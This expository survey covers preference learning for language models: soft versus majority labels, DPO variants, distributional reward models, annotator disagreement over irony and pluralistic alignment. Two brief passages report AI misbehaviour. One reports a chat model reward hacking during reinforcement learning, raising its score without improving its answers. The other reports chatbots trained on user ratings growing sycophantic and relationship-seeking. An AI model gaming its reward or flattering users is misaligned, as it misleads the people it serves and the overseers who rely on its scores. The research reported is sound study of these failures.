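*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) found a problem with training on soft labels. In one test, models wrote plans for everyday activities such as going to see a film. A judge preferred plans from a model trained on hard labels to GPT-4's in 66.2% of cases, but preferred plans from a model trained with the soft-label loss in only 35.7%. Yet the soft-label model was better on average at predicting which of two plans the labeller preferred. The paper's explanation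 is that the soft-label loss teaches a model to match preference probabilities, whereas a chat model has to produce one good answer.

The paper's alternative multiplies the gap by 2μ − 1 before calculating the loss:

−log σ((2μ − 1)g)

This raised the success rate to 72.4%. At μ = 0.5 the alternative loss is constant, so a tie has no effect, as if the developer had dropped it. At μ = 0.6 and g = 0, the alternative loss and the ordinary soft-label loss widen the gap with equal force. The ordinary loss stops widening it at 0.41, but the alternative loss continues without limit. The alternative loss therefore uses the soft label to weight each comparison rather than to reproduce a 60–40 split.

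A version of PaLM 2, a Google language model, produced both the labels and the verdicts, so the experiment provides little evidence about human disagreement. The problem may also be smaller with a separate reward model, because the developer can scale up its rewards before training the chat model.

*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) uses the chat model's own preferences, once training is under way, to estimate whether each recorded label is right, reversed or close to a tie. It then mixes three losses, which reinforce the label, reverse it or keep the gap between the two responses small. A judge preferred the method's responses to those of ordinary DPO 60.5% of the time on average across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, compared with 55.5% for the next-best method.

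In the same experiments, a method that softens all labels did worse than ordinary DPO in 18 of the 21 results for models trained on the main dataset. This is weak evidence against annotators' soft labels. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that such smoothing gives every pair the same uncertainty. The method therefore assumes the same chance of error for a deadpan joke as for a simple sum. Cho and colleagues' method can treat these two cases differently, but it relies on the model's own judgement. If the model is biased against irony, the method may reverse correct labels that favour an ironic reply. The researchers tested for this kind of self-confirmation and report that the method remained stable.

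The best direct evidence on reward models comes from Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*. Using four datasets with several judgements per comparison, they trained Bradley–Terry models on soft labels (the proportion of annotators who preferred each response) and on majority labels. Which labels gave higher accuracy depended on the dataset. On RewardBench, soft labels gave 71.7% accuracy and majority labels 75.9% after training on MultiPref, compared with 79.4% and 77.7% after training on HelpSteer3. Majority labels tended to make the predicted probabilities less accurate.

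Fang and colleagues then used the reward models trained on MultiPref to train a small chat model. When they picked the highest-scoring of several responses, soft and majority labels did about equally well. But during reinforcement learning, the chat model trained on majority-label rewards soon began to write worse responses. They attribute this to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without improving its answers, and don't report the same rapid decline with soft labels. Majority labels exaggerate the reward gaps, which may make reward hacking easier. They measured response quality with another reward model, so human ratings could differ.

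A developer who already has a model trained on hard labels may get most of the benefit of soft labels without retraining, by adjusting the model's probabilities, which takes little compute. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) studied 9,553 comments that annotators had graded for the severity of cyberbullying. It compared a model trained on the annotators' distributions with one trained on hard labels, after adjusting both models' probabilities in the same way to fit observed labels. The model trained on distributions predicted the human distribution better in nine of ten test splits. But when both models were scored against a single held-out label, its Brier score, the average squared error of the probabilities, was better by only 0.009.

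### Predicting disagreement about irony

None of those experiments involved irony, but two of the four datasets in the LeWiDi-2025 competition covered irony or sarcasm. One was the Conversational Sarcasm Corpus, with its replies to Steve, and the other was MultiPICo, a collection of 18,778 replies from Reddit and Twitter in nine languages. On average, about five people from a pool of 506 labelled each MultiPICo reply as ironic or not. Leonardelli and colleagues set two tasks for each dataset: predicting the distribution of labels for a reply and predicting the label each annotator gave it.

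For irony, the score on the first task is the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and actual shares. If 60% of annotators call a reply ironic and the system predicts 80%, the "ironic" and "not ironic" shares are each off by 0.2, so the score is 0.4. For sarcasm, which annotators rated from 1 to 6, the score measures how far the predicted ratings would have to move along the scale to match the real ones. On the second task, the irony score is the share of individual labels that the system got wrong, and the sarcasm score is the average error as a fraction of the scale. Lower scores are better on both tasks.

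| System | Irony, distribution | Irony, individuals | Sarcasm, distribution | Sarcasm, individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-ICL | 0.422 | 0.289 | 0.746 | 0.156 |
| PromotionGo | 0.428 | – | – | – |
| McMaster | 0.439 | 0.311 | 0.803 | 0.213 |
| twinhter | 0.447 | 0.319 | 0.835 | 0.228 |
| DeMeVa | 0.469 | 0.300 | 0.792 | 0.172 |
| Always guess the commonest | 0.518 | 0.316 | 1.170 | 0.239 |
| Guess at random | 0.687 | 0.499 | 1.543 | 0.352 |

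Irony was hard to predict. The winning system, Opt-ICL, estimated the share of people who saw irony with an average error of 21 percentage points, compared with 26 for always guessing the most common distribution. It got 28.9% of individual labels wrong, compared with 31.6% for always giving the most common answer, and no other system beat that rule by a statistically significant margin. The improvement was larger for sarcasm, where the winner's average error for an individual was about 0.8 points on the six-point scale, compared with a baseline of 1.2.

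The irony scores look worse than they are because five people are a small sample. Suppose 60% of all possible annotators would call a reply ironic. A system that predicted exactly 60% would still differ from the share among five randomly chosen annotators by an average of 17 percentage points, a distance of 0.33. No system could have reached a distance near zero on such replies without information about the five specific annotators.

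This helps explain why the three teams with the best overall results predicted each annotator's label first and then combined the predictions. The competition identified the annotators of each reply, so a system could raise its estimate of irony when three of the five were people who very often labelled replies ironic. However, PromotionGo predicted the distribution directly, without annotator information, and its score for irony was statistically tied with the winner's. It trained several models to minimize the competition's distance measure and averaged their predictions.

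Sorensen and Choi (2025) describe the winning system in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*. They trained a 12-billion-parameter model on more than 40 other datasets, many with varied human judgements, and then on each of the competition's datasets. To predict an annotator's label, they showed the model as many of that person's earlier labels as would fit in the prompt, about 16 for irony and 29 for sarcasm. The model gave a probability for each possible label, and for irony they averaged these probabilities over the reply's annotators.

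They also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. Giving the model only one earlier label per annotator raised the error for individuals from 0.289 to 0.305 for irony and from 0.156 to 0.185 for sarcasm. Leaving out demographic details raised it to 0.295 for irony and made no difference for sarcasm. Earlier labels probably helped more because they show directly how much evidence a person needs before calling something sarcastic. Age and gender, the only details available for the sarcasm data, are at best weak clues to that. Leaving out the competition's own training data raised the errors most, to 0.316 for irony and 0.191 for sarcasm.

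Demographics may be more useful to smaller models. The McMaster team found that nationality and ethnicity improved its predictions, though its system did less well overall.

The runner-up, DeMeVa, gave GPT-4o ten of each annotator's earlier labels. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* that the models they tested often predicted unanimous answers for replies that looked straightforward but divided people. In one example, a user recalls when a few small Indian coins could last a whole day, and another replies, "How old are you?" More than half of the annotators thought this reply was ironic, although nothing in the post clearly suggests irony.

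DeMeVa was nearly as good as the winner at predicting individuals' labels for irony, but much worse at predicting the distribution of labels. Its method may have contributed to this gap. It asked for a single label per annotator, so if GPT-4o estimated that each of five people had a 40% chance of seeing irony, it would output "not ironic" five times. Averaging the probabilities, as Sorensen and Choi did, would give 40%.

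The competition's main limitation for reward modelling is that every annotator in the test also appeared in the training data. A chatbot serves people who have never labelled anything for its developer, so the developer needs to know how opinions vary among users in general. Knowing the habits of 506 annotators may not help much with that.

### What a 60–40 label leaves out

With five independent annotators and a true share of 0.6, the standard error of the recorded share is

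√(0.6 × 0.4 / 5) ≈ 0.22

A share of 0.4 or 0.8 would therefore be unsurprising. Reducing the error to 0.05 would take 96 annotators per comparison, far more than most projects can afford. In one of the datasets that *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses for soft labels, three to five people judged each pair. A reward model can average out these errors over many similar comparisons, but a developer can't tell from one comparison's soft label whether that joke divides people.

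The share may also leave out people with no preference. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* excludes ties from one of its datasets. A label of 0.6 could then come from six people who prefer the password joke and four who prefer the plain warning, even if ninety others see no difference.

Even an exact share of 0.6 can describe very different situations. It could mean that 60% of people love the password joke and 40% find it insulting, or that everyone finds the two replies almost equally good and would choose the joke 60% of the time. Both cases lead to a reward gap of 0.41, but a wrong choice matters much more in the first, where the joke would offend 40% of users.

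A developer could often distinguish these cases by asking the same annotators again some weeks later. People with firm opposing tastes would mostly repeat their answers, while people who were nearly indifferent would give the same answer only about 52% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model can't capture this difference because it can represent disagreement only by shrinking the gap between two rewards, as Fang and colleagues note. To capture it, the developer would need a reward model that also predicts how much opinions of a response vary.

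## Reward models that represent disagreement

A distributional reward model predicts a spread of scores for each response, so in principle it can distinguish a response that people disagree about from one that everyone rates as middling.

### What a single score adds up

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects annotators' choices but is missing from the reward model's input. This includes an annotator's tastes and whether the annotator noticed a joke. It also includes how annotators interpret the labelling instructions, since those who interpret them differently may in effect be labelling for different goals.

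The paper proves that if annotators compare every pair of responses equally often, a Bradley–Terry model ranks the responses by Borda count, a well-known voting rule. A response's Borda count is the average share of comparisons it wins against the others. The reason lies in the slope of the loss, σ(g) − μ. At the minimum, the slopes for each response a add up to zero, so

Σ σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ P(a preferred to b)

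where both sums run over the other responses b. The left side grows with r(a), so a response that wins more comparisons gets a higher reward. How much an annotator cares about the result makes no difference.

Suppose 60% of annotators recognise the sarcastic reply about the public password spreadsheet as a joke, and 40% read it as sincere advice. They compare it with a plain warning and with a vague answer, "That depends on the spreadsheet." The table shows how much each group values each reply and which rewards fit their choices, with the vague answer's reward set to zero.

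| Response | Value if read as a joke (60%) | Value if read as sincere (40%) | Average value | Comparisons won | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic reply | 6 | −10 | −0.4 | 60% | 1.24 |
| Plain warning | 5 | 5 | 5 | 70% | 1.55 |
| Vague answer | 2 | 2 | 2 | 20% | 0 |

The sarcastic reply has the lowest average value because people who take it literally might follow it, but the reward model places it far above the vague answer. The model's ranking also depends on which other responses are in the data. Without the vague answer, the sarcastic reply beats the warning in 60% of comparisons and gets the higher reward. Adding the vague answer, which is nobody's first choice, gives the warning a higher reward than the sarcastic reply.

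Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. If everyone who enjoyed the joke claimed to prefer the vague answer to the warning, the warning would win only 40% of its comparisons and the sarcastic reply would come first.

Ordinary training ranks responses by average value when hidden context adds the same random variation to every response. Irony violates that condition because people's readings of the sarcastic reply differ far more than their readings of the warning. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover this ranking from comparisons alone, however many it has. The ranking can be recovered from graded ratings of single responses, because a least-squares fit to such ratings converges to each response's average.

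Average value isn't always the better rule, though. It protects a minority with a lot at stake, such as low-income students who need to hear about a grant that most of a chatbot's users would rather skip. But it also gives the most influence to the people with the most extreme reactions, which the researchers warn could be dangerous.

### How often annotators divide, and why

*Distributional Preference Learning* shows what can go wrong in theory, and *Diverging Preferences* measures how often real annotators disagree. The second paper uses the individual labels behind two public datasets: MultiPref, with about 10,000 pairs of responses and four annotators per pair, and HelpSteer2, with about 12,000 pairs, including those that Nvidia had dropped for high disagreement. It counts a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless all the labels were ties or slight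 preferences. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged.

The researchers then read samples of these pairs and sorted the disagreements into ten causes. A pair could have several.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in writing | 14% | 22% |
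| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |

The other four causes concern refusals. They mattered mostly in MultiPref, where 20% of the sampled pairs set one kind of refusal against another.

Response length was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets, and underspecified prompts accounted for about a fifth of cases. For example, one user asked the chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described itself as a robust and scalable server, while the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. Both are reasonable readings of the request.

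The study's ten causes of disagreement don't include misread irony. A disputed joke would probably be classed under taste or errors, so the study can't show how often annotators disagree because some missed the irony. The researchers also inferred the causes from the text instead of asking the annotators, and they agreed only moderately with each other on the causes, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58. Their finding that most disagreement comes from individual preferences is plausible for length and formatting, but an annotator who favours the longer response may also have skimmed both.

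### Divided pairs look like settled ones

The researchers trained several reward models from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. One was a regression model trained on combined HelpSteer2 scores. Its predicted scores for the two responses differed by 1.57 points on average where annotators agreed on a winner, and by 0.86 where most saw a tie. Where some annotators strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other, the average difference was 1.34, closer to the figure for a clear winner than for a tie.

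Training on every annotator's label did not solve the problem, even though pairs that split annotators evenly pull the gap between the two responses' rewards towards zero. A reward model learns from many pairs and has to predict from the text alone which ones will divide people. If annotators usually prefer longer responses, the model may give a long response a clearly higher reward even on a prompt where half of them would want a short one.

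The researchers compared how well models could pick out strongly divided pairs using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen divided pair gets a higher "divided" score than a randomly chosen agreed one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For a Bradley–Terry model, the natural sign of a divided pair is a small reward gap. Using that sign, Bradley–Terry models trained on majority labels did slightly worse than guessing, scoring 0.458 on MultiPref and 0.482 on HelpSteer2.

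### A mean and a spread for each response

The alternative in *Diverging Preferences* gives each response a normal distribution of rewards. The mean μ estimates how good people find the response overall, and the standard deviation σ estimates how much their judgments differ.

When annotators compare responses A and B, the model assumes that the difference between their rewards is also normally distributed, with

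mean = μ_A − μ_B

variance = σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B

The correlation ρ accounts for annotators who judge two similar responses alike. In training, the researchers set ρ to the share of annotators who declared a tie, multiplied by a constant chosen on separate data.

Fixed thresholds turn the difference into a label. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one of 0.5 to 1.5 in either direction as a slight preference, and anything larger as a strong preference. The area under the curve in each region is the predicted share of annotators who give that label.

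In two example pairs, ρ = 0 and all four responses have the same mean. Each response has a standard deviation of 0.3 in the first pair and 2 in the second.

| Predicted label | Standard deviation 0.3 | Standard deviation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A strongly preferred | 0% | 30% |
| A slightly preferred | 12% | 13% |
| Tie | 76% | 14% |
| B slightly preferred | 12% | 13% |
| B strongly preferred | 0% | 30% |

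A Bradley–Terry model would give both pairs a gap of zero.

The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the annotators' actual labels and the prediction. If q is the actual share of a label and p the predicted share, the loss is

Σ q log(q / p)

summed over the five labels. Suppose two annotators strongly prefer the password joke and two strongly prefer the warning. The researchers add 0.05 to every predicted share and rescale, so that no label has a probability of zero. With that adjustment, the loss is about 2.5 for the narrow distributions and 0.6 for the wide ones. Training therefore widens the distributions for responses like these.

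After training, the response with the higher mean counts as the better one. To find divided pairs, the researchers compare the gap between the means with the spreads by computing |μ_A − μ_B| − λ(σ_A + σ_B). A low result suggests a divided pair. They tune λ on separate data.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
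| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and spread, with the loss of Siththaranjan and colleagues | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and spread, with the loss over labels | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Classifier of individual scores | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The mean-and-spread model was as accurate as Bradley–Terry at predicting annotators' choices and better at finding divided pairs. The earlier version by Siththaranjan and colleagues, which ignores ties and the strength of preferences, was much less accurate. The best detector was a classifier that predicted how many annotators would give a response each of five scores. It rated a response as divisive if it predicted that some annotators would give the lowest score and others the highest.

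These detectors are still weak. About 11% of MultiPref pairs are strongly divided, or 110 in a thousand. If the scores for divided and other pairs follow bell curves of equal width, a developer who uses a detector with an AUROC of 0.615 and accepts false alarms on 20% of the other 890 pairs would find about 37 of the 110, along with 178 false alarms. Picking 215 pairs at random would find about 24. The improvement is useful for deciding which comparisons to send to more annotators, but it's far too small to justify treating any single flagged pair as divisive.

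### What the spread means

A reward model can fit the data well even if its predicted spread doesn't measure disagreement. Fang and colleagues prove that if annotators can only pick A or B, doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves the predicted choices unchanged. In their experiments, a plain mean-and-spread model trained on such choices performed about as well as Bradley–Terry. Its means and spreads were strongly correlated, so the spread added little information. The thresholds in *Diverging Preferences* help because, with them, this doubling would turn many predicted ties into preferences. That may be one reason the paper's loss worked better than the earlier one.

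Fang and colleagues address this by adding two coarse judgements of each response, such as whether it is better than "bad" and whether it is "good". Suppose the thresholds for these judgements lie at rewards of −1 and 1. If 84% of people place a response above the lower threshold and 16% place it above the higher one, its mean reward is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. If the shares are 60% and 40%, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is 3.9, because fewer people place the response between the thresholds.

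Adding these judgements to MultiPref raised accuracy on RewardBench from 71.7% for Bradley–Terry with soft labels to between 78.4% and 82.1%. But accuracy on a second benchmark, PPE-P, fell from 59.3% to between 56.3% and 58.2%. The extra judgements came from an existing reward model or language models, not people. Some of the gain on RewardBench may therefore come from copying a stronger judge, and the spreads may not reflect how much people differ.

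A bell curve is also the wrong shape for ratings of a response that people either love or hate, because it peaks in the middle. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) found that 24% of HelpSteer2 responses received both low and high helpfulness ratings. The paper's reward model starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a score, as image generators refine noise into a picture. Running this process 32 times gives a set of scores that can form several clusters.

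The clusters track disagreement to some extent. The model predicted separate clusters for 63.2% of the responses with both low and high ratings, but also for 37.6% of the responses whose ratings differed by at most one point. A second cluster is therefore only weak evidence that people disagree. Even a perfect prediction of two clusters would not show whether people disagree about the joke or some of them missed it.

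### Avoiding responses that divide people

Developers can use a spread to penalise responses that some people rate very low. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on Anthropic's comparisons, where annotators had labelled one part of the data for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. A reward model trained on the mixture gets no information about which goal applied to which pair. Much the same problem would arise if a developer merged comments labelled under a literal rule with comments labelled under an intended-meaning rule.

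The researchers tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a harmful answer out of a chatbot. A standard reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25.1% of the time. A distributional model, which assigned a probability to each of several possible scores, did so 32.1% of the time when the researchers compared average scores, and 13.4% when they compared the scores at the bottom 1% of each distribution. The distributional model's accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard model.

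The distributional models also indicated a possible problem with the combined dataset. The text explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. A developer who merges two sets of labels and sees a similar drop should check whether the annotators followed the same rules.

Ranking by near-worst scores would heavily penalize the sarcastic password reply, which is reasonable if some users might follow it. It would also penalize a harmless joke that a few people find unfunny, so a chat model trained this way could become duller as well as safer.

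### Committing, covering both readings, or asking

Suppose 60% of the users who ask for a pasta recipe without further details want an ordinary dish and 40% want a vegan one. The reward gap between the two recipes is log 1.5, or about 0.41. At the theoretical optimum, with a penalty of strength 0.1 for departing from the starting model, the odds of the ordinary recipe grow by a factor of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. A chat model that started out offering each recipe half the time would then offer the ordinary one about 98% of the time. It would reproduce the 60–40 split only if the penalty had a strength of 1, but developers choose the strength to limit drift from the starting model rather than to match users' preferences.

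The chatbot can give both recipes, or ask whether the user eats animal products, instead of committing to one reading. Which of these it learns to do depends on how the reward model or judge scores them.

*Diverging Preferences* tested a language-model judge on underspecified prompts from CocoNot, a collection of requests that chatbots should not simply carry out. Replies that covered several readings scored 8.48 out of 10 on average, and replies that asked for clarification scored 6.94. The replies came from three chatbots, and the two groups may not have answered the same prompts, so the type of reply may not explain the whole gap. Covering both readings may also be better than asking for clarification when a prompt has only two readings and the answers are short.

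Still, the judge scores only one turn, so its score reflects the drawback of a clarifying question but not the better answer that the question makes possible. The researchers found a similar pattern in WildBench, a benchmark of real users' requests. They used their classifier to find the 50 most divisive prompts and identified eight as underspecified. For six of those eight, one of the chatbots asked for clarification, and that chatbot lost in five. Six cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they are consistent with the CocoNot scores.

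In MultiPref, the judge also named a winner about as often when annotators disagreed (73.8% of pairs) as when they agreed (73.1%). A chat model trained on such a judge's labels would probably learn to ask fewer questions, even where users would welcome them.

The researchers recommend removing divisive prompts from general benchmarks. That would stop the benchmarks from penalising chatbots for asking clarifying questions, but they would no longer test how a chatbot handles an unclear request. Scoring the conversation after the user has answered the question would keep those prompts and give the chatbot credit for what it learned by asking. It would also expose pointless questions. For example, a chatbot deserves a low score if the user has already asked twice for something shorter and it responds to the ten-page comment by asking whether they want that.

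### Rewards for particular people

A chatbot that already knows a user is vegan doesn't need to ask about diet, so several projects try to learn a separate reward for each annotator. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) keeps the amount of data manageable by fitting a small number of shared reward functions and a set of weights for each person. Suppose one function measures wit and another clarity, and the password joke scores 3 points higher than the plain warning on wit but 3 points lower on clarity. The joke then leads by 1.8 points overall for someone who puts 80% of the weight on wit and 20% on clarity, but trails by 1.2 for someone who puts 30% on wit and 70% on clarity.

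The best test with real users of training chatbots on each person's own ratings found only a small benefit. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited back people who had rated chatbot responses two years earlier for PRISM, a dataset with 1,500 participants from 75 countries. The 530 who returned talked to four chatbots without knowing which was which. The first had learned a separate set of numbers for each participant from their old ratings. The second had trained on everyone's pooled ratings. The third received a description of the participant in its prompt, and the fourth was an ordinary Llama model.

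Participants preferred both newly trained chatbots to the other two, but the personal version was only slightly better than the pooled one. The original participants had given about 46 ratings each, which may be too few to learn a person's tastes, and those tastes may have changed in two years. Training on the ratings also made the chatbots more sycophantic and more likely to try to build a relationship with the user. People rated both traits favourably in short conversations, so a model that predicted each person's ratings more accurately would not necessarily serve that person better.

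Pooled models leave a lot unexplained. In *PEBS* (2026), a reward model trained on pooled PRISM comparisons predicted 64.0% of the choices of 278 people outside the training data. A much smaller model was only about three percentage points less accurate. Some of the remaining errors must reflect differences between people, but others come from careless or inconsistent choices, and the accuracy figure doesn't show how many there are of each.

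Collecting enough comparisons from every person is expensive, so some projects have language models imitate the missing annotators. Kirk and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. It reproduced the overall ranking of the chatbots but predicted individual judgements far less well than people's own repeated answers did. Such imitations are more accurate for some people than for others, so *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that allocates a limited number of human labels to where they are predicted to improve people's outcomes most. The method improved predictions even for people outside the training data.

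*Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) points out that many of these methods also need to know who gave each label. Public datasets often omit this information, and a new user has no history. Kirk and colleagues' personal model defaults to a generic setting for new users, which makes it similar to ordinary pooled training.

### Matching a population

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* trains a small group of reward models without using annotators' identities. For each pair of responses, the training aims to make the weighted share of models that prefer response A match the share of annotators who did. For the password joke, models with 60% of the weight would rank the joke first and the rest would rank the warning first. The researchers train the models one at a time, each on the error left by the earlier ones.

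On four datasets, two to four such models matched the annotators' shares better than any single model that always picks a winner. Such a single model is easy to beat, since it is wrong by 0.4 on every 60–40 pair. A Bradley–Terry model trained on soft labels can predict 0.6 directly. The group's advantage is that each member ranks the responses definitively, so a developer can train a separate chat model using each one.

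The reward models in a mixture need not correspond to real groups of people. Infinitely many mixtures of opinions produce the same preference shares for every pair of responses, so pairwise data can't identify the true one. Pairwise comparisons also don't show how many people would rank a response first out of three or more. A developer who labels one model "people who like sarcasm" is therefore guessing that it represents such a group.

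The developer can use the resulting chat models in three ways: show the user several answers, let the user choose a model, or pick a model at random in proportion to its weight. Random choice keeps the range of answers wide, which is useful for stories and other creative work. But it often gives people the wrong answer. If 60% of users prefer the joke and the chatbot tells it to a random 60% of them, the share who get the reply they prefer is

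0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52

Always telling the joke would satisfy 60%. Asking users about their taste, or learning it, could satisfy nearly everyone.

Developers can also train a language model directly on the spread of people's answers. Jo (2026) did this in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, using a small Llama model and American opinion surveys. On questions left out of training, the average distance between the model's answers and the public's fell from 0.22 to 0.13. But a model trained to match answers from the quiz show *Family Feud* lost creative ability. A model that matches a survey is useful for forecasting opinion, but less suited to users who want a single answer, such as a recipe.

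### One reply in the end

Chua and colleagues object that training designed to respect diversity can still reduce several acceptable answers to one. A chatbot usually sends one reply, so it needs a rule for choosing that reply when opinions differ. One option is to maximise the average reward across types of user. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reviews work by Shirali and colleagues showing that this rule gives the best single policy under certain conditions. Using the rule may also require knowing which type of user gave each label, which datasets often don't record.

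The diffusion reward model was right on 80.8% of one benchmark's helpfulness comparisons. When Wang and colleagues let it skip the 30% of comparisons it was least sure of, accuracy on the rest rose to 88.1%. When it had to choose a response every time, subtracting a penalty for spread from the average score improved results by between 0.06 and 0.38 percentage points. The predicted spread was therefore much more useful for deciding when to skip a comparison than for choosing the better response. A chatbot can act on that only if it can do something other than answer an unclear request, such as ask a question, and if its training doesn't penalise it for asking.
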